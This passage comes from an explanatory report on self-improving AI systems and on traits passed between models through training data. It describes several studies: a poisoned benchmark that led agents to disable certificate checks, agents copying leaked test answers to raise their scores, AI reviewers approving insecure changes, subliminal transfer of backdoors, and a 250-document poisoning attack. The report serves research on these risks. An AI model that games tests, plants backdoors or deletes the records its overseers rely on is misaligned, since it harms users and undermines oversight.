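1. It picks a parent from the archive. The chance of picking an agent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. Under a simple version of this rule, the system would pick an agent that solves 30% of its tasks and has one child three times as often as an agent that solves 40% and has four. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
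2. A model reads the logs of the parent's performance on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 tasks and gives it more only if it does well enough.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

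Keeping weaker agents helped the DGM find better ones. The best agent it found on one benchmark had two ancestors that scored below their parents. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed the archive, so that the system always built on its latest working version, one bad change made later progress harder.

Over 80 rounds in the 2025 experiments, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which uses real bugs from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The agents made sensible changes to their own code that a human engineer might have made, such as replacing single lines instead of whole files, or making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best.

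The agents in that run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has since been deprecated, so their scores are a poor guide to what coding agents can do now. The improvements also carried over to other models, which is a more lasting result. With the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes later systems that vary the method. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. A system like Live-SWE-Agent has no pause between versions when a person could look at the change.

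### Making the improvement procedure editable

The DGM cannot change the procedure that proposes its changes. It can still get better at improving itself, because both its tasks and its self-modifications are programming work. An agent whose task was writing poetry would not benefit in this way, because getting better at poetry would not make it better at editing code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a *task agent*, which carries out tasks, and a *meta agent*, which modifies agents. The meta agent can edit the whole program, including itself. In the notation of Pu and colleagues, the system can now revise its update function *U*.

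The researchers tested the system on two tasks outside ordinary software repair. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. These are median scores on tasks that the agents had not seen, from five runs of each method:

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
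| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM that the researchers adapted to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from zero in paper review overstates the gain, because the starting agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The difference between Hyperagents and the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant. On Polyglot, Hyperagents went from 8.4% to 26.7%, about the same gain as the DGM's. Hyperagents did save people the work of adapting the improvement procedure to each new subject.

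A further experiment comes close to the test for recursion in *Who Improves the Robot?*, because it compares what the old and revised improvement procedures achieve. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 attempts to build an agent for grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The starting meta agent achieved a median gain of 0.0, and the evolved ones achieved 0.630. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 0.620, while transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100. So the improvement procedure itself had got better, and the improvement carried over to a subject on which it had not evolved.

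There is less evidence that such gains build on one another. After the meta agents had continued to change for 200 rounds of mathematics grading, those with previous experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

Some of what the meta agents added would help a human overseer. They wrote code to track scores across generations and kept notes in plain English. One note recorded that a change had over-corrected and the agent was now accepting 94% of papers. But a meta agent that can write such records can also delete them, so an overseer would still need a separate log. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept one, and ran the agents' code in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) with no general access to the network.

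The meta agent also could not change the tasks, the evaluation or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. *Hyperagents* describes these restrictions as good for stability and safety, but also as a limitation that future work might remove. In preliminary trials, the system could already revise how it chooses parents.

### Scores that rise for the wrong reason

In all these systems, the evidence that a change helped is a score, but some variants have raised their score without fixing the fault it measured. Pu and colleagues cite a study by Song and colleagues in which the scores used to accept updates rose while externally measured correctness fell.

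Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found a related problem while preparing an experiment on Hyperagents. The agents worked in copies of code repositories from which the hidden tests and reference solutions were supposed to have been removed, but both remained in the version history. In early trials, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the history and copied the answers, which shows that a stronger model can turn an unnoticed flaw in a test into a higher score. The DGM had the same leak. This does not show that the published scores are wrong, because the older models in those experiments may not have exploited it. Roesner and Kohno closed the leak before their main runs.

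### An insecure instruction that outlived its cause

The experiment tested whether an outsider could corrupt a self-modifying agent by supplying only benchmark tasks. Roesner and Kohno took the idea from a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson about compilers, the programs that turn source code into software a computer can run. Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to other programs and copies its malicious code into any new compiler it builds, so recompiling from clean source code does not remove the malicious code.

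Roesner and Kohno built their benchmark around a common security mistake, turning off certificate checks. When a program fetches a page over HTTPS, it checks a certificate that confirms the server's identity. Without this check, an attacker can impersonate the server and read or alter the traffic. Each of the five tasks was to write a short program that fetches a page, but the test servers had *self-signed* certificates, which nobody else vouches for, so a program could pass only by turning the check off. This is sometimes reasonable, for instance when connecting to a company's internal test server, which makes the benchmark look innocent. A clean version of the benchmark was identical except that its servers had trusted certificates.

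The researchers let agents evolve on one version or the other, then gave them ten new tasks, three times each, that involved ordinary public websites and did not mention certificates. Besides the DGM and Hyperagents, the experiment included the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which edits its own instructions and has three AI reviewers examine each change.

| System and model | Insecure programs out of 30, poisoned benchmark | Clean benchmark |
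|---|---|---|
| Altered DGM, gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Altered DGM, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Altered DGM, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | none reported |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | none reported |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

Where the attack worked, it worked on practically every task. But the 30 programs in each run come from a single evolved agent, so the evidence that evolution goes wrong in this way rests on one or two runs per combination. Contaminated agents also turned off the check in most programs that fetched a page only as part of another job, such as installing a software package.

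In SICA and Hyperagents, the fault was a written instruction. Sonnet's version in SICA was to provide a way to disable the check "when needed", but the agent then disabled it on every new task. Someone who had read only the instruction would have underestimated its effect.

The DGM was harder to attack. It is normally prompted to propose improvements to general coding ability, not fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials it never produced the kind of tool the attack needed. Roesner and Kohno had to rewrite the standard prompt, which a real attacker in their scenario could not do. As far as they know, the protection was accidental, because the prompt was meant to prevent overfitting to the benchmark.

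SICA's reviewers did not stop the attack. In the Qwen runs, all three endorsed turning off the check everywhere because it raised the score. In the Sonnet run, SICA's own meta agent flagged the change as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it, but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction remained. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer to veto insecure changes. It approved the change in the first generation, reasoning that the check would make the agent fail its tests, but insisted on a safe version in the next. An AI reviewer that knows the agent's score can apparently accept the same trade-off as the agent.

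To find out whether the fault would go away, the researchers took one contaminated agent from each system and let it continue evolving on four different benchmarks:

| Later benchmark | Altered DGM | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, as before | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Clean | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tests plus one certificate task | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tests designed to penalise this fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

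The clean benchmark had almost no effect, because a program that skips the check still works on a server with a trusted certificate, so nothing selected against the instruction after it stopped being useful. The general security tests failed to remove the contaminated component because their certificate task did not mention HTTPS, and the agent often solved it without using that component.

Only the last benchmark helped, and designing it required knowing exactly what was wrong. Even with that benchmark, only Hyperagents deleted the instruction. SICA made it conditional, and the DGM added a safe tool alongside the insecure one.

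Restoring an old version would be simpler. The DGM's archive records every accepted change, so an operator who knew when the fault entered could go back to the version before it. But the operator would have to notice the fault first, and neither the benchmark score nor further testing on clean tasks would reveal it. Roesner and Kohno expect ordinary code-scanning tools to catch this particular mistake easily, and they expect attackers to look for subtler ones.

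The result has other limits. Every task in the benchmark was poisoned, and nobody knows whether a few poisoned tasks among hundreds of clean ones would have the same effect. The researchers also tried planting a backdoor, but this mostly failed because the models treated it as a quirk of the test data. The attack seems to work only with a common programming mistake that causes no visible trouble.

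An agent can also lose safe behaviour without an attacker. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined losses through an agent's memory, the tools it makes, and its training on its own output. Pu and colleagues cite findings that harmless additional training, or accumulated experience alone, can weaken a model's safety behaviour. The cause is similar to the one that let the insecure instruction survive. If the score does not measure safety, a system can lose safe behaviour without lowering its score.

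### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes argue that self-modifying systems are mathematically unpredictable. They usually cite Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

The certificate fault shows why. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever turn off the certificate check. For any program *P* that leaves the check alone, we can build a new program that runs *P* and then turns off the check. The new program turns off the check only if *P* finishes, so the checker could tell whether any such *P* will finish or run forever. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

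This limit applies equally to programs that modify themselves and to fixed programs, and engineers routinely verify particular fixed programs. The theorem shows only that any checker must sometimes fail to give an answer.

A rule for accepting changes can cope with that by rejecting whatever the checker cannot settle. The Gödel machine ignores every rewrite it has not proved useful, so it never has to decide whether an arbitrary rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem concerns functions over infinite domains, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. Similarly, anyone can find out whether a program turns off the check within its first million steps on a given input by running it for that long.

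Such a rule rejects many good changes. For example, a checker that refused any code capable of turning off the certificate check would also block legitimate uses on internal servers. The rule may still be worth having for a few very important properties.

A more serious difficulty for agents like these is that nobody knows how to prove what a language model will do with an English sentence containing "when needed", although a person can verify that a piece of Python never calls a certain function. One response is to put the protection outside the agent, for example by running its programs on a network that refuses connections to servers without valid certificates. This limits what the programs can do on that network without anyone having to predict what the agent will write, but it does not protect someone who runs the same programs elsewhere.

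### Trusting a successor's reasoning

Checking every change separately becomes slow if a system makes many of them. Ramana Kumar, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, explained in *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI*, an interview with Creighton (2019), that the goal is to delegate. People would want a system to build a successor too capable for them to assess in advance, and they would have to trust the first system to reason correctly about the successor's safety.

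A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this difficult for systems that rely on proof. Suppose that the parent reasons with a formal system *T* and wants a successor that uses *T* as well. It cannot foresee everything the successor will do, so it looks for a general guarantee that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action is safe. Writing □φ for "*T* proves φ", Löb's theorem states:

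$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

In words, *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ itself. If the parent had its general guarantee, *T* would therefore prove every action safe, including the harmful ones. The parent can still prove the guarantee for a successor that uses a weaker formal system. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation could prove less.

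This matters even for the Gödel machine, because a rewrite that installs a new proof searcher makes all later decisions depend on that searcher's proofs. The DGM and Hyperagents avoid the obstacle by accepting successors that do well on tests, without proving anything about them, so they also lack the guarantee that the proofs were meant to give.

Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about itself, but it doesn't limit what people can reasonably believe about the system. Mathematicians trust standard arithmetic even though it cannot prove its own consistency. People could likewise keep a small, fixed proof checker outside the system and require every successor to submit its proofs to that checker. Each change would still need its own proof, so this gives up the delegation Kumar wanted, but no generation would have to guarantee that the next is trustworthy.

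Kumar also considered allowing only limited kinds of self-improvement. He thought separating the safe kinds from the unsafe ones would be so hard that anyone who managed it would probably have solved the whole problem. Roesner and Kohno's results give this view some support, because letting an agent edit its own instructions seems like a modest permission, yet it was enough to cause a lasting security fault.

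### Predicting outcomes without predicting moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky has used chess to distinguish predicting a system's actions from predicting their outcome. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its moves. If they could have, they would have played as well as it did. They could still expect it to win, because they knew it was searching for moves that lead to a win.

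Knowing how these agents are selected can make the general result predictable even when the details are not. Nobody told the DGM to replace single lines of code instead of whole files, but anyone who knew how it selected agents could have expected its benchmark score to rise. Roesner and Kohno could not have predicted the wording of the insecure instructions, but they designed the benchmark to produce instructions of that kind. They then listed the conditions that seemed to make the attack work and used the list to find new faults, including a failure to check the digital signature on login data. Agents evolved on a benchmark for this fault made the mistake in 43, 15 and 35 of 48 programs on the altered DGM, SICA and Hyperagents respectively, while the starting agents never made it.

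Knowing what a score rewards can tell people a good deal about where a self-modifying system is heading, but less about its side effects, because a benchmark measures only part of what people want from a coding agent. A chess program's makers, by contrast, want only for it to win. The forecasts also depended on details that seemed minor beforehand. The certificate attack failed against Claude Sonnet 4.5 inside the altered DGM but succeeded inside SICA and Hyperagents.

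This kind of forecast also depends on a fixed measure of success. Deep Blue could not change the rules of chess, and Hyperagents could not change how the researchers evaluated it. But researchers have begun to build systems whose evaluators do change. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, described by Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, the evaluators evolve along with the agents. To predict how that system will develop, someone would also have to predict what its evaluators will reward.

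## What passes from one model to the next through training data

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents kept their language model's weights frozen, so an insecure instruction stayed in a file that people could read. When developers train one model on another's output, a fault can pass into the new model's weights without appearing anywhere in the text. Developers often train models this way on purpose, as in *distillation*, where a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". They also do it by accident, because web crawlers collect pages that models wrote.

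### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Two papers from 2026 rebuilt the experiment and describe how the effect works: *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues) and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues).

1. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, either through an instruction or through *fine-tuning* (further training on a small set of examples).
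2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and punctuation. In the original experiments it discarded 23% to 38% of them.
4. A fresh copy of the model that the teacher came from, the student, trains on the remaining lists.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

A student model trained on a teacher model's output often names the teacher's preferred animal. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when they trained students on computer code and written reasoning, as well as on numbers.

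The trait passed only when teacher and student shared a starting model or behaved very similarly to begin with. A love of owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this, and a simplified version of it is short. Let the teacher and the student both start from the weights θ₀. The teacher takes one small training step, Δ_T, in the direction that most reduces its error on the owl examples. If *J* is the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some unrelated input respond to each weight, the teacher's output on that input shifts by about *J*Δ_T. The student then takes a small step, Δ_S, to bring its own output closer to the teacher's:

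$$\Delta_S \propto J^{\top} J\,\Delta_T \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T \propto \lVert J\,\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about. Imitating the teacher's numbers therefore cannot weaken the student's preference for owls, and usually strengthens it slightly. A student that starts from different weights has a different *J*, so the product is no longer a square and the step can point either way.

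The theorem covers only one small step, and it does not rule out the student gaining nothing. Experiments are needed to measure how much of a trait passes in practice.

### How much can pass, and when it fails

A liking for owls is harmless, and an ordinary instruction could produce it. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried more complicated traits:

| What the teacher had learned | What the student trained on | Student afterwards | Comparison |
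|---|---|---|---|
| To count letters accurately | Answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| To answer in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | Number lists | French in 23.5% of such cases | 0.0% with men's names |
| To cheat in a chess game that it could win only by cheating | Number lists | Cheated in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

The French rule is a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The student learned both the behaviour and its trigger from data that contained no names or French.

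They also tested whether a student could acquire an entirely new ability, predicting the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn this. The student's predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula. But the student learned to do this only when it could imitate the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens. With the teacher's text alone, it learned only the format of the answers. The chess result and the main backdoor result also relied on these probabilities. A company that distils its own model has access to them, but they aren't included in the model's text that a crawler collects from the web.

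In *Mechanist* (2026), a student trained only on the safe answers of an unsafe teacher gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of questions about laboratory safety, compared with 20.3% before training and 18.3% for the student of an ordinary teacher. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that an agent can inherit a preference for an unsafe action from records of safe tasks, even after strict keyword filtering.

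*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by removing the teacher's text. The student wrote its own answers and another model only scored them, but the student still picked up a hidden trait of the scoring model. A reviewer would have to examine the scores or the scoring model to find the source, because the student wrote all of the training text itself.

Nief and colleagues dispute how much of this would happen outside such experiments. Most of the experiments use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs relatively little compute. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose *rank* limits how complicated a change it can make. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They did not find it in Meta's Llama 3.1. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way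 to pass on behaviour.

That is some reassurance about training methods that change every weight, but it leaves open whether the effect occurs in large developers' training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they fine-tuned OpenAI's models through the company's paid service, and OpenAI does not disclose the service's training method. Vo and colleagues also cite other researchers who agree that the effect depends on low-rank training but regard this as a clue to how it works rather than a reason to dismiss it.

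The effect also depends heavily on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student under a prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in about 1% under Qwen's usual one. This dependence makes the trait less likely to appear in use and easier for testers to miss.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured transfer between different traits and found that a student sometimes acquires a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. The traits fall into clusters of similar ones, so a tester who knows the teacher's trait might predict the general kind of change but get the particular trait wrong.

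### What happens over many generations

Researchers at first worried more about general decay than about particular faults. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues showed that generative models lose quality and variety when each generation trains on the output of the one before, an effect called *model collapse*. This happens partly because samples can miss rare material. If one document in a thousand is in a rare dialect, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained on a sample without the dialect has no examples of it to learn from, and neither does any model trained on its output.

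Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that models do not collapse if developers keep the original data and add the new data to it. In the example, the documents in dialect would remain in the training data for every later generation. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) cites further work that supports this reply. Keeping the original data addresses the loss of variety, but it does not necessarily correct a fault that arrives with the new data.

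Vo and colleagues tracked how often models mentioned owls over ten generations. Each student was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on number lists from the previous model. The first teacher, trained on text about owls, mentioned them in every test answer. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth. After the large initial drop, each generation's rate was about 86% of the previous one's at first and about 93% later.

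So the trait faded slowly, and it persisted even when the answers no longer showed it. Without the system prompt, the tenth generation mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but the models' *activations*, the values that a network computes as it processes a prompt, had still shifted in the same direction as those of the teachers that preferred owls. The researchers then computed the difference in activations between a tenth-generation student and the original model. When they added this difference to the original model's activations, that model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers, also without a system prompt.

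These figures come from three chains of models, two of which the researchers chose because most of the teacher's number lists passed the filter. Eight teachers that differed only in their random seed all mentioned owls every time, but the share of their lists that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. A chain in which few lists passed the filter never transmitted the trait.

Roe and colleagues asked whether traits ever grow stronger. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a general tendency to misbehave, and repeatedly trained new models on the previous models' output. Another model scored each trait out of 100. They counted a run as *amplification* if the score rose at least 15 points above its starting value in the fourth round or later.

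When each round started from the original model and only imitated the previous round's output, traits mostly faded or stayed level. Traits grew in 12 of the 270 runs that used documents written by the models. In runs that used chat answers, the outcome depended on small details. Optimism grew in a run that began with 24 examples but faded almost to nothing in one that began with 26. When traits did grow, the writing usually deteriorated in ways anyone would notice, in one case into strings of lucky emojis.

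Continual *preference training* gave a different result. This method trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely. Roe and colleagues always treated the latest model's answer as better and the original model's as worse, and they started each round from the previous round's weights. Traits grew under a wide range of settings, and the answers mostly stayed coherent. The growth almost entirely disappeared when each round started from the original weights instead.

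They attribute the contrast to the training objective. Imitation makes an imperfect copy, so some of the trait is lost each time. Training on a preference for the newer answer over the original pushes the model in the same direction every round. Their set-up exaggerates this push, because real users do not always prefer the newest model. But users do tend to reward agreement, and building each version on the last, as Microsoft's Foundry does, resembles the case in which traits grew more than the one in which they faded. Restarting from an early model is a safeguard, but the developer then has to repeat the training for whatever it still wants from the later rounds.

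### A small fault over ten generations

A simple calculation shows why the rate of growth matters so much. Suppose 0.1% of a model's outputs contain some fault, and each generation of training multiplies that share by 1.5. Checks on the training data then remove a fraction *r* of the faulty outputs. After *n* generations the share is

$$f_n = 0.1\% \times \left[1.5\,(1-r)\right]^n$$

| Checks remove | Growth per generation | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
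|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | × 1.5 | 0.76% | 5.8% |
| 20% | × 1.2 | 0.25% | 0.62% |
| 40% | × 0.9 | 0.059% | 0.035% |

Doubling the strength of the checks makes the final share about 18 times smaller, because the growth factor falls from above 1 to below 1. The fault shrinks whenever *r* is greater than 1 − 1/1.5, or one third, so checks that miss most of the faults can still be good enough if they catch more than a third in every generation.

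Only the growth factor has been even roughly measured, and the measurements don't support 1.5. Vo and colleagues' later generations give factors of 0.86 to 0.93. With a factor of 0.9 and no checks, the fault would follow the bottom row of the table. Roe and colleagues' continual preference training shows that factors above 1 are possible, but they scored how strongly a model expressed a trait, and a rise in that score can't be converted into a share of faulty outputs. Both groups also started with strong traits they had put in deliberately, and neither tracked a fault that begins in one output in a thousand.

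The 20% and 40% values for the checks are assumptions. The filter in Cloud and colleagues' experiments discarded a similar share of the data, but that is a different quantity, because the filter removed badly formatted answers and the trait passed through the rest. To measure *r*, a developer would need to know how many faults the checks missed, which requires a second, better check.

The calculation also holds *r* constant, which is probably optimistic. Checks remove the most visible faults, so the next generation learns from the less visible ones, which the same checks may catch less often. Early growth would also be hard to notice. In 10,000 outputs, a rise from 0.10% to 0.12% means 12 faulty ones instead of 10, which could easily be chance.

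### Documents that anyone can plant

Keeping old data prevents model collapse, but it also keeps anything planted in it. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported how much planted material an attacker needs in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The collaboration included Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. A model that learns the pattern writes gibberish whenever it sees the phrase and behaves normally otherwise. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data.

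Attacks using 250 documents worked at every model size, while 100 documents were not reliably enough at any size. People had generally assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to attack. According to Anthropic, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. They would make up about 0.0035% of the data for the smallest model trained on the standard amount for its size. The attack worked about equally well in both cases, so adding more clean data did not weaken it.

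The researchers chose gibberish, a harmless and conspicuous behaviour, because it is easy to measure. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters, or for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, and the backdoor has to survive later training. Anthropic argues that the number of documents was rarely the real obstacle, since anyone able to get one page into the data could make that page longer.

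The finding still matters for any system that learns from the open web, because a reviewer who inspects a random sample of the data will almost never find any of 250 documents among hundreds of millions. A backdoor can also pass partially to a student model through data that contains neither the trigger nor the behaviour, as Dubiński and colleagues showed with their French rule. However, they deliberately fine-tuned the backdoor into the teacher, so these experiments did not test the full route from a planted web page to a student model.

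### Text about AI that misbehaves

People can also influence a model unintentionally by writing about AI. The web contains a great deal of fiction, journalism and research about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, and a model trained on it might learn that AI assistants behave this way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test in which they trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. They then gave the models scenarios with one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as avoiding a shutdown.

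| Training data | Misaligned choices | On topics that the added documents did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly influenced the answers. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker than the evidence that good examples help. Extra text about misaligned AI raised the rate by only six points, and did not raise it at all on topics the added documents did not cover. Picking at random between two options would also give 50%, so the models in the first and third rows may have had little preference.

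All four models then went through the same further training for safety and helpfulness. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra text about misaligned AI ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

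The added documents described scenarios like those in the test, which probably accounts for some of the improvement, though the last column suggests that memorisation was not the only cause. The models are small and were tested on two-choice questions, and Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run of each. These results do not show whether a large model that chooses well on such questions would also act well when it has tools and a long task.

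If the effect holds for larger models, the web is part of a slow feedback loop in which a model misbehaves, people write about it, and a later model trains on what they wrote. Nobody controls what people write, but a developer can add its own documents to the training data. In this experiment, adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and adding them only in the last 1% of initial training still gave most of the benefit.

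### The "Supervising AIs improving AIs" agenda

Quintin Pope, working with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, proposed a research agenda on these problems when GPT-4 was new. They expected future systems to improve themselves mainly by looking for better training data. A system would find a gap in its abilities, gather data to fill it (perhaps by running experiments with many copies of itself), and train itself or a successor on that data.

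Language models already help choose training data. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text whose makers used a language model's ratings to find the pages with the most educational value. Another project, Craw4LLM, uses a model to decide which pages to crawl. It got over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while visiting only 21% of the pages. In both projects, people designed the procedure and chose what the model should look for. Yang and colleagues expect stronger models to take over those decisions too.

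Pope considers improvement through data riskier than improvement through algorithms, because a model gets most of its behaviour from its data. In his example, a model with a slight bias against a group of people cleans its successor's training data by removing "factually implausible" texts. If it finds favourable texts about the group less plausible, it removes more of them, and the successor is more biased. A further worry is *semantic drift*, in which a model's words gradually stop meaning what people take them to mean. Pope says that using reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics problems can make its final answers more accurate while its written steps contain more mistakes. People who supervise a model by reading its reasoning would then learn less from it.

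He also gives reasons to think drift may be manageable. Most improvements to training algorithms so far seem not to affect a model's values. A new architecture, for example, does not make a model more hostile or more biased. Existing alignment methods should therefore mostly carry over to new designs, perhaps after some tedious adjustment. Small amounts of old data can also help a model keep what it has learned. In one study he cites, researchers at Meta kept almost all of a model's performance on earlier tasks by making old examples just 1% of the new training data.

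The last reason is weaker than it seems, because the study measured only abilities the researchers already knew to test, and a model can keep all of them while its attitudes change. Pope himself notes that when a system repeatedly chooses which old examples to keep, its choices can build up a bias.

Roe and colleagues' results support part of Pope's optimism, since traits rarely grew stronger through imitation alone. But in his example of the biased model, the model also selects the data it writes or rewrites, and selection can push in the same direction every time, much as preference training does. Chen and colleagues trace self-confirming loops to weak evaluation signals, and a model's own judgment of what is plausible is among the weakest such signals.

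To catch changes that nobody thought to test for, the agenda proposes sampling many conversations from a model before and after training, clustering them by topic, and having another model label each cluster. If 90% of the conversations in a cluster labelled "positive statements about geese" come from the new version, training has probably made the model more positive about geese. The method would work well for a change like GPT-4o's flattery, which appeared in ordinary conversation. It would have missed the owls in Vo and colleagues' tenth generation if the testers had left out the system prompt.

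## AI companies whose models help to build the next model

Pope expected models to shape their successors mainly through training data. At Anthropic and OpenAI, models now also write code, run experiments and diagnose failed training runs, while people choose the goals and decide what goes into the next model. If this work speeds up progress with every generation, people will have less time to examine each new model. But models can do a great deal of research without causing this acceleration.

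### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. His argument runs as follows, with step 3 added because he left it unstated:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
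3. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it could design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine could design a better one still, and so on, which would produce an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. People who quote his conclusion often leave out this condition.

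The first three steps are hard to dispute if such a machine exists. The fourth doesn't follow from them, because each machine might improve on the last by a smaller amount. If the first gain is 10 points and every later gain is half the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. The missing premise is what the philosopher David Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Whether this is true of AI research is an empirical question.

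Good also started from a machine that outperforms everyone at everything. Today's models help with some parts of research, so a useful account has to cover partial help too.

### When growth slows, stays exponential or runs away

In the simplest growth model, the rate of improvement depends only on present capability, *C*:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = c\,C^{\phi}$$

Here *c* sets the initial pace, and φ is the strength of the feedback. When capability is 1% higher, progress is about φ% faster. The table shows how long each doubling of capability takes if growth starts at 10% a year.

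| φ | First doubling | Second | Third | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | Percentage growth slows |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | Exponential |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | Infinite in year 10 |

No real system becomes infinitely capable, so the last row can only describe progress up to some limit. In the first row, capability keeps rising and the feedback helps, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

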